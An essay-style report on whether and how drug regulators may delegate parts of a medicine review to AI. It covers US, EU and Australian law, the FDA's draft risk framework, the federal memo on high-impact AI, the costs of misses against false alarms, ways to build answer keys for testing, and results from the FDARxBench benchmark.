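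### Signing a review that an AI wrote

Suppose an AI drafts the whole review of a new drug and an office director signs the approval. This formally satisfies the rule about outsiders, because the director holds the power and nobody has tried to transfer it. Whether the director has considered the evidence is still an open question, and depends on what happened between the draft and the signature.

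An approval drafted by software is legally as sound as one written by people if reviewers checked the draft against the trial data and the director read it and discussed it with them. The director relied on staff, as directors always have.

The case is harder when the director carefully reads an AI's review that no one has checked. The director might claim the same freedom to rely on summaries that Schmidt had, but Schmidt's summaries came from staff who had worked on the rules for years and could answer his questions about them. When Chief Justice Hughes allowed "competent" subordinates to sift the evidence, he could assume they were people with training and a supervisor. The agency can't assume the same of an AI, so it would need another reason to think the AI competent at the task, such as test results. Without one, the director has appraised only a document about the evidence, which may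 have left out the most important evidence. I expect a court would find this troubling if it learned of it.

A court might not learn of it, however, because the 1941 decision keeps lawyers from asking.

A director who signs an approval without reading the review has failed to consider anything, but the presumption that officials do their duty would usually still protect the approval. Computer systems could weaken that protection. An access log might show that nobody opened the review before the director signed, and a court might accept that as the strong showing that Judge Friendly required.

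Industry lawyers Dwyer, Shapiro and Cato (2025) write in *5 Open Questions About FDA's AI-Assisted Review Plans* that if applicants know an AI was used, its use could become a topic in appeals within the agency after an unfavourable decision. Applicants can raise the point only if someone tells them about the AI. The lawyers also ask whether the AI will support the reviewers' decision or unduly influence it, and point out that the FDA asks the same question of companies that sell decision software to doctors.

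Wrongful approvals are less likely to reach a court than wrongful refusals. A company whose drug the FDA has approved has no reason to sue, and others may not be able to. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Supreme Court held that doctors who opposed the abortion drug mifepristone had no standing to challenge the FDA's decisions to relax the conditions on its use. If an AI overlooks a safety problem and the FDA approves the drug, the patients at risk may have no practical way to test whether the official considered the evidence.

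### Automated decisions in EU law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. The GDPR binds the national medicines agencies. EMA and the Commission come under a separate regulation for EU institutions, and Article 24 of that regulation contains much the same right.

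In its SCHUFA judgment (C-634/21) of December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU made it harder for a regulator to avoid Article 22 by having a person make the final decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and sells the score to banks. A woman whom a bank had refused a loan asked SCHUFA about her score, and SCHUFA answered that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The judges also saw that people would otherwise lack legal protection, because the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA, which could, claimed to have decided nothing.

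This reasoning applies well to an AI-written assessment. If a committee adopts the AI's conclusion almost every time, the AI's output is arguably the decision and the vote a formality. Frequent agreement doesn't prove this, because the committee would also agree with an AI that was nearly always right. One would have to know whether the committee would have noticed when the AI was wrong.

But Article 22 protects only human beings, and most applicants for a medicine are companies, which can't invoke it to challenge a refusal. Trial participants can't invoke it either, because the decision to authorise a medicine is not about any one of them, even though the submission contains their data. A trial investigator might well have a claim, though, if an agency used an AI to score individual investigators for likely fraud and acted on the scores. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording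 Article 22 as a list of the situations in which automated decisions are allowed, but its proposal would not extend the protection to companies.

Applicants have a better argument in the duty of careful and impartial examination, which protects companies too. In *Technische Universität München* (C-269/90), the Court of Justice held in 1991 that an authority with technical discretion must examine all the relevant aspects of a case carefully and impartially. The university wanted to import a Japanese electron microscope without paying customs duty, which was allowed only if no European manufacturer made an equivalent. The Commission consulted a group of experts, whose opinions it always followed, and decided that an equivalent existed. The Court held the decision invalid, finding nothing to show that the experts had the knowledge of chemistry, biology and geography needed to judge the university's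 research.

The Court objected that the Commission had always followed its advisers without making sure they were competent to advise, not that it relied on advisers at all. If an AI took the advisers' place, the same reasoning would almost require evidence that the AI is reliable, although the Court did not say how much evidence would be enough. The judgment comes closer than any other law discussed here to providing a legal basis for a level of proof.

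In 2019, the Court annulled a Commission decision on an oestrogen cream for breach of the duty to be impartial (*Dr. August Wolff*, C-680/16 P). The committee's lead rapporteur worked for the German agency that had been in litigation with the company over the same product. A legitimate doubt about impartiality was enough, so the company did not have to prove that the rapporteur was biased. An applicant might make a similar argument against an AI whose developer had close commercial ties to a competitor.

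The EU's AI Act places few requirements on a regulator's use of AI to assess medicines, and it does not require EMA to prove that an AI assessor is accurate before using it. The Act's strictest duties for public bodies apply to high-risk systems. The areas it lists as high-risk include policing, migration, the courts, and decisions on whether a person qualifies for public benefits, but not the assessment of a company's medicine. The Act also treats AI inside some regulated products, such as medical devices, as high-risk, but this applies to the products a regulator examines, not to the tools it uses to examine them. Some lighter rules do apply to the regulator. For instance, an agency that lets applicants talk to a chatbot generally has to make sure they know it is one.

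### Australia's computer decisions

In Australia, section 7C of the Therapeutic Goods Act 1989 lets the Secretary of the health department arrange for computer programs, under the Secretary's control, to make decisions under the Act. The law then treats the program's decision as the Secretary's own. This suits the listing of low-risk products such as vitamins, where the company certifies that its product meets set conditions and the regulator does not evaluate it first. Read literally, section 7C also covers the registration of a new prescription medicine. But the Act requires an evaluation of that medicine's quality, safety and efficacy, and section 7C does not make up for a poor evaluation or establish that the program was fit to make the decision.

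Without such a provision, a computer's output may not count as a decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a tax officer entered information into a template system, which produced a letter telling Mr Pintarich that he could settle his debt by paying a lump sum. The letter described the sum as including interest. He paid, and the tax office later demanded more interest. He argued that the letter recorded a decision to release him from it. Two of the three Federal Court judges disagreed, holding that a decision normally requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it, and that no officer had concluded that he should be released from the interest.

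Justice Kerr dissented. He thought that the legal meaning of a decision had to adapt to automation, and that it was unfair to let an agency disown an official letter because nobody had thought about it. The High Court declined to hear an appeal. Under the majority's view, if a medicines regulator let an AI issue approvals without a law like section 7C, a company could start selling its medicine in reliance on an approval letter and then learn that the regulator had never approved it.

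### Whether the law already forbids delegated approval

The argument that delegated approval is already illegal in the US starts from the drug statute, which has no counterpart to section 7C. Congress gave the approval decision to the Secretary, and courts let the Secretary delegate it only to subordinates unless Congress has allowed more. A program is not a subordinate officer, so it can't hold this power, and the officials who do hold it may not pass it on. Officials who sign whatever the program recommends have in practice handed it the decision, and the D.C. Circuit refused to let agencies disguise a transfer of power as advice. The 1936 *Morgan* decision also supports the argument, since an official who has seen only the AI's conclusion has not appraised the evidence. The statute also presupposes that qualified experts can judge whether a drug works, which is hard to reconcile with an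 approval that no expert has thought about. In Europe, the microscope case supports a similar argument against a committee that always follows an untested adviser.

The reply is that an accountable signature is enough, because the law requires a decision by an authorised official and a signed approval is one. If the drug turns out to be dangerous, Congress and the public know whom to blame, which removes the main reason for distrusting outsiders. Officials have always signed documents that they could not have checked in full, and since 1941 courts have declined to ask how closely they read them. If a commissioner may rely on a staff summary of 20,000 letters, it would be strange to forbid a director to rely on a more accurate summary by a machine.

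The first argument is right about an approval that no person makes. If the FDA let software issue approval letters on its own, the approvals would probably be unlawful, and the agency would need Congress to change that. The argument is also persuasive against a standing practice of signing whatever the AI produces, though an applicant would struggle to prove that such a practice existed. The reply is right about most current regulatory uses of AI, in which the AI searches, summarizes or drafts and a person with authority then decides.

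The reply goes too far in treating the 1941 decision as permission not to look. That decision limits what lawyers may ask an official, and the justices reached it on the assumption that officials, like judges, do their work conscientiously. An agency that adopted AI to do less of the work would be relying on that assumption while making it less true. A signature identifies who is responsible for the decision, but it doesn't show that the signer, or anyone else, had good reason to trust the AI.

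## Choosing tasks and setting the level of proof

The evidence that justifies trusting an AI depends on the task. Software that reliably detects a missing document may be useless at judging whether a trial compared the right patients. A regulator therefore has to divide a review into tasks before deciding what to delegate and how much proof to require.

### Six tasks and five questions

Most of the work in a drug review falls into six kinds of task. Reviewers check that the submission is complete, find the passages relevant to a question, recompute the company's analyses, and check that its documents are consistent. They also judge whether the trials were well designed and weigh the drug's benefits against its risks.

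A hypothetical AI does one consistency check. It compares an applicant company's study data with its safety summary, which describes the harms seen in its trials, and reports any serious safety problem the summary leaves out.

Five questions help decide how much proof a task needs. Is there a checkable right answer? How much discretion does the law leave? How serious would a mistake be? Could the regulator reverse it? Would anyone notice it? The table gives rough answers, assuming nobody repeats the AI's work.

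| Task | Checkable answer? | Legal discretion | Cost of a mistake | Reversible? | Would anyone notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking completeness | Yes | Little | Usually some delay | Yes | Usually, once a reviewer needs the document |
| Finding passages | Partly, since it is hard to prove that nothing is missing | Little | Low to high, depending on the passage | Until approval | Rarely, if a passage is missing |
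| Recomputing an analysis | Yes, once the method is fixed | Little | High | Until approval | Often, if the result differs from the company's |
| Checking consistency | Mostly | Some, for example over what counts as serious | High | Until approval | Rarely, if the AI reports nothing |
| Judging trial design | For some defects only | Considerable | High | Until approval | Sometimes, through other reviewers |
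| Weighing benefit against risk | No | The most | The highest | Only in part | Perhaps after years of use |

The completeness check here covers only whether the required documents are present, not whether they are good enough to permit a full review.

Before a drug is approved, a regulator can correct an error, though doing so causes some delay. After approval, it can change the label or withdraw the drug, but it can't undo the harm to people who have already taken it. A mistaken refusal also harms patients, who wait longer for a drug that works.

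Mistakes in one direction are often easier to notice than mistakes in the other. If an AI recomputes a company's analysis and gets a different number, someone will look for the reason, but nobody has a reason to look if the AI's error happens to reproduce the company's number. Similarly, false alarms in the safety check come to light, but misses usually don't.

Published tests suggest that AI does best where the answer can be checked. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* (Baser, 2026) divides the work of health economists, who assess what new treatments are worth, into clerical and inferential tasks. Extracting data is clerical, and the result can be checked against the source. Estimating a treatment's effect is inferential, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the treatment. In one study the paper cites, covering 12,814 data extractions from 107 trials, a model was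 right 96.2 percent of the time and people 95.3 percent. People working with the model reached 97.9 percent, and the time fell from about 87 minutes to 15.

Results for searching varied much more. Models that screened titles and abstracts for relevant studies found between 42 and 96 percent of them, depending on the test. In another comparison, on 234 publications, people working alone found 88.7 percent of what they were looking for, an AI working alone found 48.4 percent, and people working with the AI found 80.6 percent. People working with the AI had higher overall accuracy than people alone (97.0 against 90.1 percent), so a regulator that looked only at accuracy would have missed that they found less.

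Baser gives an example from inferential work in which better prediction did not produce a better answer. Researchers tried to reproduce a randomized heart failure trial, PARADIGM-HF, using data on patients outside the trial. To compare similar patients, they first had to predict who would receive the drug. A simple model predicted this fairly well and led to a hazard ratio of 0.93, meaning that bad outcomes occurred at 93 percent of the rate in the comparison group. A machine-learning model predicted it much better but led to a hazard ratio of 0.61, which was further from the randomized result of 0.81. The randomized result had a wide margin of error, from 0.61 to 1.06, and this is only one example. Still, the researchers needed a randomized trial to score the estimate, though not to score the prediction.

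These studies come from health economics and used models of different ages, so their error rates don't carry over to a drug review.

There is evidence against letting a language model sort the tasks as well. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, asked four models whether a fixed procedure could settle a given requirement or whether it needed judgment. For example, comparing dates is enough to check that "logs are retained for twenty-four months", but no procedure can settle whether a disclosure is "adequate". The models agreed almost perfectly on obvious cases but poorly on 231 requirements from the EU's AI Act and from guidance for American stockbrokers. GPT-4o classed 41 of these as checkable by a fixed procedure, while Llama classed 145 that way. More detailed instructions made the models agree more often but did not make them more accurate.

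Rhodes took most of the correct answers from another language model, and none of the requirements came from medicines law. The four models were also old by late 2026, although a newer reasoning model that Rhodes added made the same kind of error. The more dangerous error is to treat a judgment as a mechanical check, because nobody then sends the case to a person. A regulator can avoid the problem by having its own scientists and lawyers sort the tasks in advance. An agency has only a few dozen kinds of check to sort, whereas Rhodes was concerned with software that must sort every rule as it acts.

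The strength of proof required should depend on the cost of a mistake and the chance of noticing and reversing it. A modest trial and occasional spot checks would be enough for a completeness check. For the safety check, the regulator needs to measure how often the AI misses problems before it stops repeating the work, because afterwards it will seldom learn of a miss. The kind of proof available also depends on whether the AI's output can be checked. The regulator can score recomputed numbers, but it has no answer key for weighing a small risk of liver failure against relief from migraine. Where the law leaves discretion, accuracy is not enough, because the law also restricts who may exercise that discretion.

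### The FDA's draft framework for companies

The FDA has already written a method for matching proof to risk, though for companies' AI. In FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft from January of that year, the agency recommends seven steps for a company that uses AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality:

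1. Define the question that the AI will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, including what the AI will do and what other evidence will bear on the question.
3. Assess the risk of relying on the AI.
4. Plan how to show that its output is credible.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Record the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the AI is good enough for that use.

The level of proof depends mainly on the third step. The FDA defines risk as a combination of the AI's influence (how much its output counts relative to other evidence) and the consequence of a wrong decision. It tells companies to rate the two separately; a wrong decision has the same consequence however little the AI contributes to it.

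The FDA illustrates this with two invented drugs. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so in earlier trials every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants an AI to predict who is at low risk and can go home. The AI's influence is high because its prediction alone would decide who goes home. The consequence of an error is also high because someone wrongly sent home could have the reaction far from help. The FDA therefore rates the risk as high.

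Drug B is an injection in multidose vials, and an AI examines images of every vial to check whether it holds the right volume. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also measures a representative sample from each batch by other means, which makes the AI's influence low and the overall risk medium.

As risk rises, the FDA expects stricter performance criteria and fuller documentation. A company should test the AI on data not used to develop it and report the margin of error for every result. If the evidence falls short, the company can use other evidence to reduce its reliance on the AI, test more rigorously, add controls, change the model, or revise or abandon the use.

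The question for the safety check is whether the summary reports every serious problem in the data. If the AI makes the only comparison, its influence is high, and so is the consequence, because the agency could approve a drug without knowing about one of its harms. A reviewer who independently repeated the comparison on a sample of submissions would lower the AI's influence, though probably by less than in the vial example. Vials from one batch come off the same filling line, so a sample reveals a good deal about the rest, but different companies' omissions have different causes. The agency could use a sample to estimate the AI's overall miss rate, but not to identify an unsampled submission that leaves out a death.

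The framework has two gaps as a guide to delegation. It sets no pass marks, so a company and the FDA can agree that a use is high-risk and still disagree about whether a 5 percent miss rate is acceptable. It also mentions whether anyone would notice a mistake only in a footnote, which acknowledges that some risk tools include this factor. That question is among the most important of the five for checks that look for omissions.

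The comment period closed in April 2025, but according to Baser the draft was still not final as of September 2026. Even in a final version, the recommendations would not bind companies or the agency. In June 2026 an FDA official said that companies wanted practical examples, according to *DIA*, a RAPS conference report. Tala Fakhouri, listed in the draft as the drug centre's contact, has since left the agency. She told PharmaVoice that even the fastest guidance would probably take a year, which she called "very slow" for AI.

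### Whether the FDA should meet the same standard

The draft does not apply to the FDA's own reviewers. Suppose a company ran the hypothetical AI on its own safety summary and offered the result as evidence that the summary was complete. Under the draft, the company would have to define the use, assess the risk and show how well the AI performs. An FDA reviewer could run the same AI on the same data for the same purpose without doing any of this, even though a missed harm would affect the same patients.

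There is a case for requiring stronger evidence from the regulator than from companies. The FDA reviews what a company's AI produces, but nobody routinely reviews the FDA's review, so an error there is more likely to go uncorrected. A fault in a safety check used across applications could also affect all of them, while a company's faulty model may damage only one.

A common standard would not need a new office. The drug centre's AI Council already oversees both the centre's internal AI and its policy on AI in regulatory decisions, according to FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*.

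The usual objection, that people review what the agency's tools produce, holds where reviewers really redo the work, because the AI then has little influence and needs little proof. But under the draft, a company can't lower its risk rating just by promising that someone will look at the output. The manufacturer in the vial example lowers it by measuring vials separately. Where a person works with the AI, the FDA tells companies to evaluate "the performance of the human-AI team" and not only the model. By its own rule, the agency would have to test how well its reviewers catch the AI's mistakes before relying on them. Companies are also unsure how human review affects the risk rating, and Baser reports that the American drug industry's association has asked the FDA to clarify this.

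Companies' motive to present their AI favourably is a reason to ask them for more documentation, but it doesn't make the FDA's AI any more accurate. The agency has its own reasons to be optimistic, including review deadlines and a shortage of staff.

The FDA's draft excludes some uses of AI, such as making a company's internal workflows more efficient, provided they don't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. If the same exclusion applied to reviewers' tools, it would cover taking minutes and routing correspondence, but not searching for unreported deaths.

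The argument for a common standard therefore applies wherever the AI's work replaces a reviewer's. The FDA could reasonably skip some of the paperwork it requires from companies, but it has no good reason to omit the risk assessment or the test.

### The budget office's rules for high-impact AI

Federal rules do bind the FDA, though they apply to few of its tools. The White House issued them in April 2025 as memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Executive Office of the President, 2025). They cover both new and existing AI, whether the agency built it or bought it. According to National Law Review, an agency must test and monitor its high-impact uses, train the people who oversee them, make sure those people can intervene, and offer affected individuals a remedy or an appeal. The memo also calls for an independent review before an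 official accepts the risk. If a high-impact AI performs poorly, the agency must have a plan to stop using it until the problem is fixed. If the agency can't adequately reduce the risk, it must give up the AI. In this respect the memo is stricter than the FDA's draft, which only makes recommendations.

M-25-21 merged the previous administration's separate categories for AI that affects people's rights and AI that affects their safety, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. Whether a use falls in the merged category depends on whether the agency decides that the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a significant decision. The health department had decided this about none of the FDA's uses.

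The vial example shows how the memo's test differs from the FDA's method. Independent measurements back up the AI that inspects vials, so its output might not be a principal basis for releasing a batch. An agency using such a tool could then conclude that the memo's special precautions didn't apply. Under the FDA's draft framework, the same tool is a medium risk and needs a fair amount of evidence. Because the memo uses a threshold instead of a scale, an agency gains a good deal by describing a tool as just below the threshold.

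The answer also depends on which decision is being considered. The hypothetical AI would rarely be a principal basis for approving a drug, because an approval draws on dozens of other findings, but it would be the entire basis for finding that the safety summary leaves nothing out. That finding affects patients' safety, so the more natural reading of the memo would put the AI in the high-impact category, though the agency makes that classification itself.

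The memo gave agencies 365 days, until April 2026, to document their compliance. In a 2026 analysis, the Federation of American Scientists treated the memo as the current rule and found that it leaves more to each agency's discretion than the memo it replaced, which makes consistent implementation harder. Reviewers at the FDA and another agency could therefore use the same model for similar work under quite different safeguards.

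### How much to delegate

People disagree about how far delegation should go, even if the evidence is good. Many regulators say that AI should only support human work. The FDA publicly describes its AI as designed to help employees. Fakhouri told PharmaVoice that she did not believe the agency used AI for final decisions, and that everyone should be happy if AI augmented the staff's work. According to Baser, Canada's Drug Agency, which assesses the value of medicines, has adopted the principle of "augmentation, not replacement" for AI in the evidence that companies send it.

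This position keeps responsibility clear and lets a regulator start using AI before anyone has settled how to test it. Its weakness is that "support" covers too much, including a search for omissions that nobody repeats. To make the position meaningful, the regulator would have to say which work people will still do independently, and doing that work would use up some of the time the AI saves.

Others would allow delegation once an AI performs at least as well as human reviewers. The FDA and EMA have not adopted this standard for their own reviews, but the FDA's draft guidance for companies could allow something close to it. In the draft's Drug A example, the AI alone decides which patients go home. The FDA does not rule this out, but it asks for more evidence because the risk is high. The argument for delegating is that if an AI misses fewer hidden safety problems than people do, keeping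 the judgment with people exposes patients to more of those problems.

EMA and its collaborators surveyed 273 people, including regulators, patients and industry staff, and every group put the accuracy and reliability of AI tools first among research priorities (Taylor, 2026, *Euro Roundup*). The respondents were choosing research topics and did not say that an accurate AI should replace a reviewer.

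It is hard to show that an AI matches human reviewers because doing so requires knowing how often the reviewers are wrong. Without that figure, a regulator may expect the AI to be perfect or, just as easily, assume that it outperforms tired reviewers. It is also unclear what counts as matching when the AI is better at one thing and worse at another.

The strictest position is that people should make value judgments no matter how accurate the AI becomes. The clearest examples in the sources come from American health insurance. Baser cites a 2024 federal rule that bars private Medicare plans from denying a patient admission on the basis of an algorithm alone, and a California law that requires a licensed physician to review decisions about whether care is medically necessary. As Baser describes them, neither makes an exception for an algorithm that outperforms doctors. The federal rule restricts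 only denials, which makes sense when the patient wants the care. A medicines regulator would need to worry at least as much about automated approvals.

The best argument for this position is that accuracy has no clear meaning for a value judgment. Two experts can agree on every fact about a drug that relieves severe pain and occasionally causes a stroke, and still disagree about approving it. An AI trained on past decisions could predict what the agency would have done, but a correct prediction would not show that the agency was right. No one could hold the AI accountable for the choice, either.

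The opposing argument is that people make these judgments inconsistently, and that an AI applying the same published weights to every drug might treat applicants more fairly than a series of committees. That is a reasonable case for using an AI to apply the weights, but someone still has to choose them and answer for the choice. Giving people the final vote is also not enough to keep value judgments with them, because software that decides which harms count as serious makes part of the judgment before a committee sees the file.

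These positions can be combined. A regulator could delegate recomputation and consistency checks once tests justify it, use AI to support judgments about trial design, and leave people to weigh benefits against risks. But even a consistency check involves a value judgment, because someone has to decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid one missed error.

### What a miss costs compared with a false alarm

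Suppose the regulator tests the hypothetical AI on 1,000 files, each containing one applicant's study data and safety summary. In 50 files, the summary has a serious omission. Reviewers check the same files independently. Each checker makes at most one report per file.

| | Reviewers | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions found | 45 | 47 |
| Omissions missed | 5 | 3 |
| Miss rate | 10% | 6% |
| False alarms | 19 | 95 |
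| Share of the 950 sound files with a false alarm | 2% | 10% |
| Share of reports that are real | 70% | 33% |

The AI finds two more omissions than the reviewers and raises 76 more false alarms. Overall accuracy is as misleading here as it was for the redaction software. The reviewers are correct on 97.6 percent of the files and the AI on 90.2 percent, but a program that never reported anything would score 95 percent. Accuracy also gives missing a hidden death the same weight as raising an unnecessary query.

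Let *M* be the harm from a miss and *F* the harm from a false alarm. The reviewers' errors do a total harm of 5*M* + 19*F*, and the AI's do 3*M* + 95*F*. The AI's total is lower when 2*M* is greater than 76*F*, so judged on errors alone, the AI is the better choice only if a miss does more than 38 times as much harm as a false alarm.

If looking into a false alarm takes a reviewer four hours, the break-even point is a miss that does as much harm as losing 152 hours of reviewer time, or about four working weeks. It is not obvious whether a miss is worse than that. An unreported pattern of liver failure surely is, but some omissions would not have changed the decision or the label, and a reviewer in another discipline might have found others anyway. False alarms can also make patients wait longer for the drug, if each one leads to a formal question and the review pauses for the answer.

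A test can measure how many misses and false alarms the AI produces, but it can't determine what ratio between them is acceptable, because they affect different people. Misses harm patients who take the drug, while false alarms burden reviewers, companies with nothing to hide, and patients who are waiting for treatment. Someone with a fatal disease and no other options may reasonably accept a higher risk of a miss than a healthy person considering a vaccine. Statisticians have no special authority to settle such conflicts. An accountable official should set the ratio and give reasons, and might well set different ratios for different kinds of drug.

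The official should also set the ratio before seeing the results. The reviewers perform better at a ratio of 30 and the AI performs better at 50, so anyone who already knows the counts can choose the winner by choosing the ratio. If nobody sets a ratio, the developers will in effect set it for the agency when they adjust how readily the AI reports a problem.

The break-even ratio of 38 also depends on how common omissions are. If the miss rates and false alarm rates stay the same, the ratio is 2(1 − *p*)/*p*, where *p* is the share of files that contain an omission. It is 38 when 5 percent of files contain one, 8 when 20 percent do, and 198 when 1 percent do. The same AI could therefore be worth using only on applications from companies with a poor record.

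So far the calculation treats all misses alike. If the AI's three misses included two deaths and the reviewers' five were all minor heart rhythm changes, the AI's lower count would be misleading. An agency could weight the most serious misses more heavily, or refuse to delegate the check if the AI missed any death that reviewers found.

It also leaves out the labour that the AI saves, which may be the main reason for using it. Suppose the AI saves an hour of a reviewer's time on each file, for a total of 1,000 hours. At four hours each, the extra false alarms would use only 304 of those hours. If each miss is valued at 152 hours, the agency would still gain overall from an AI that missed nine omissions, nearly twice as many as the reviewers. But patients would bear the risk of the extra misses while the agency saved time. A regulator that didn't want to make that trade could require the AI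 to miss no more than reviewers do before counting any time saved.

All these figures take the counts as exact. With only 50 omissions in the files, a difference of two misses could easily be luck.

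## Testing the AI before anyone relies on it

The counts in that example depend on knowing which 50 files had an omission. In a real test, someone has to establish this without relying on the AI or the reviewers it is being compared with. The answers that a test treats as correct are its reference standard. If one of them is wrong, the test can count an AI's correct answer as an error.

### Past decisions as an answer key

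Regulators have decades of decisions on file, so they can test the AI by giving it old submissions and checking whether it reaches the same conclusions as the agency. This measures how closely the AI reproduces the agency's decisions, including the mistaken ones.

Failed trials show the difficulty of scoring an AI against past decisions. A pivotal trial is a trial that a company relies on to prove its drug works, and the primary endpoint is the result it names in advance as the measure of success. Craven (2023), in *Study*, reports on research by Johnston and colleagues into 210 drugs that the FDA approved from 2018 to 2021. For 21 of them, a pivotal trial had missed at least one primary endpoint. The FDA cited success in another pivotal trial for 13 of these drugs, favourable secondary or exploratory results for 10, and, for 7, a favourable analysis that nobody had planned before the data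 came in. If an AI objected to one of those seven approvals, its answer would be scored as wrong, though a careful statistician might have raised the same objection.

Reviewers inside the agency disagree too. *Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration Regarding Approval* (MacGregor, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) examined the FDA's published files on 174 new drugs approved from 2011 to 2015 and found a recorded disagreement for 42 of them. For 12 of those drugs, the disagreement was about whether to approve the drug at all. More often it was about conditions such as warnings or further studies. The true numbers are probably higher, because staff don't write down every disagreement and the study left out drugs that the FDA refused. A test that scores an AI against the agency's final decision would mark it wrong for agreeing with the reviewers who were overruled.

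Deadlines may have influenced past decisions as well. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a scoping review from August 2026, cites research by Carpenter and colleagues, which found that after a 1992 law introduced user fees, approvals clustered just before regulatory deadlines and were associated with more safety problems once the drugs were on sale. This doesn't prove that haste caused the problems, but an agency would not want to credit an AI for matching a rushed approval.

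Studies that compare the FDA with the EMA look more reassuring. Kashoki and colleagues (2019), who worked at the two agencies, examined 107 applications from 2014 to 2016. According to Paquet's summary, the agencies' first decisions agreed in 91 percent of cases, and agreement rose to 98 percent after resubmissions and re-examinations. RAPS counted eight drugs that the EMA approved and the FDA at first turned down, and one for which the reverse was true. In the end, only the EMA had approved two of the drugs, corifollitropin alfa and ataluren. According to the EMA, the agencies diverged most often because they drew different conclusions about efficacy. The next most common reason was that companies had sent them different clinical data.

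Both agencies approve most applications, so much of their 91 percent agreement could arise by chance. Two agencies that each approved 90 percent of applications at random would agree on 82 percent of them. Agencies can also approve the same drug on different grounds. *FDA first to global follow-on* (Kim, Urushihara and colleagues, 2026) tracks 36 cancer drugs that the FDA was the first to approve, through an expedited route. The EMA later approved 28 of them. It often used the same trials but considered a broader group of patients or waited for more mature data, with a median cut-off date 136 days after the FDA's. Japan's regulator approved 15, all but one through its standard route. An AI could reach the same verdict as any of these agencies and still be wrong about which patients the evidence covers.

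Raw counts of approvals exaggerate how much regulators disagree. Lau and Seifert (2025), in *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA*, found that from 2013 to 2023 the FDA alone approved 185 new drugs and the EMA alone approved 42, but some companies may never have applied to the other agency. The agencies do sometimes disagree about the same drug. The FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab in 2021, and the EMA's committee recommended refusing it.

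### Panels, seeded errors and later outcomes

A regulator could instead ask a panel of outside experts for the right answers, but their members don't always agree with the agency or with one another. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, which covers 2010 to 2021, found that 25 of 207 votes on initial approvals (12 percent) differed from the FDA's eventual decision. In 20 of these cases, the FDA approved the drug despite a negative vote. In the other five, the panel supported the drug but the FDA never approved it. One of those drugs was volanesorsen, which won its vote by only 12 to 8. A test that treated the majority view as correct would have marked an AI wrong for siding with the eight, even though the experts were divided.

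Seeded errors avoid this problem because the testers insert the mistakes themselves. Later outcomes, such as a safety withdrawal, are appealing because they come from patients rather than from someone's opinion. Each standard suits some tasks better than others.

| Standard | Strength | Weakness | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past decisions | Plentiful and cheap | Contain the agency's own errors and compromises | Checking whether an AI follows established practice |
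| Expert panel | Can judge questions that have no mechanical answer | Slow, costly and sometimes divided | Trial design; disputed findings |
| Seeded errors | The testers know the answer for certain | May be easier to find than real errors | Consistency and completeness checks |
| Later outcomes | Independent of the original reviewers | Take years and exist only for approved drugs | Studying whether a review missed an important risk |

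Judging the AI by later outcomes can also be unfair. If a drug causes liver failure in one in every 50,000 patients and the trials enrolled 3,000, the harm probably never appeared in the submission, so missing it was not a mistake.

Testing the hypothetical AI that checks safety summaries requires both seeded errors and expert judgment. An expert can confirm a reported omission fairly quickly by comparing the data with the summary. Confirming that a summary omits nothing is much harder, because someone has to repeat the whole search. Seeding omissions lets the testers count those that both the AI and the reviewers miss, which would not appear in either's reports.

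The seeded omissions have to be realistic. Deleting every mention of liver failure from a summary makes an easy test if the data list "liver failure" twelve times. Real omissions can be subtler. A company might spread one kind of harm over several medical terms so that none looks frequent, or describe a serious event in words that make it sound mild. Specialists who have seen such cases, but who don't adjust the AI, should write the seeded versions. If the AI or a reviewer reports an omission that wasn't seeded, a panel should judge whether it is real, without knowing which of them reported it. Otherwise the test would count a real discovery as a false alarm.

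### What FDARxBench measured

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an agreed way of scoring the answers. Xiong, Fisher and colleagues released one, *FDARxBench*, in March 2026. It is based on the work of FDA staff who assess generic drugs, which involves close reading of the original drug's label (the official prescribing document). Three of the eight authors work at the FDA.

The benchmark has 17,223 questions about 700 labels. A model can answer 9,888 of them from one section of the label, and 3,400 require two sections. The other 3,935 have no answer in the label, so the model should decline to answer. A small language model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote most of the questions from selected passages, and automatic filters removed the poor ones. Three FDA reviewers rated a sample of 50 questions for relevance, to guide and check the filtering.

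Xiong and colleagues tested ten models: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 from OpenAI; Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 from Anthropic; and five models that anyone can download, from the Llama, Ministral and Qwen families. The table shows average accuracy.

| What the model received | One-section questions | Two-section questions |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 22% | 34% |
| The question and the whole label | 53% | 40% |
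| The question and the right passages | 79% | 74% |

When given the whole label, the models also had to cite the passages that supported their answers, and their citations were weak. The citation score combines how many of the right passages a model cited with how many of its citations were right. The best model scored 0.53 out of 1 on one-section questions and 0.46 on two-section questions.

The models were better at recognizing questions that had no answer. On average they correctly declined 97 percent of them, though Claude Opus 4.6 answered 23 percent. But the models also declined 17 percent of the one-section questions and 28 percent of the two-section questions that they could have answered. In a safety check, wrongly declining a question may mean that nobody looks for the harm.

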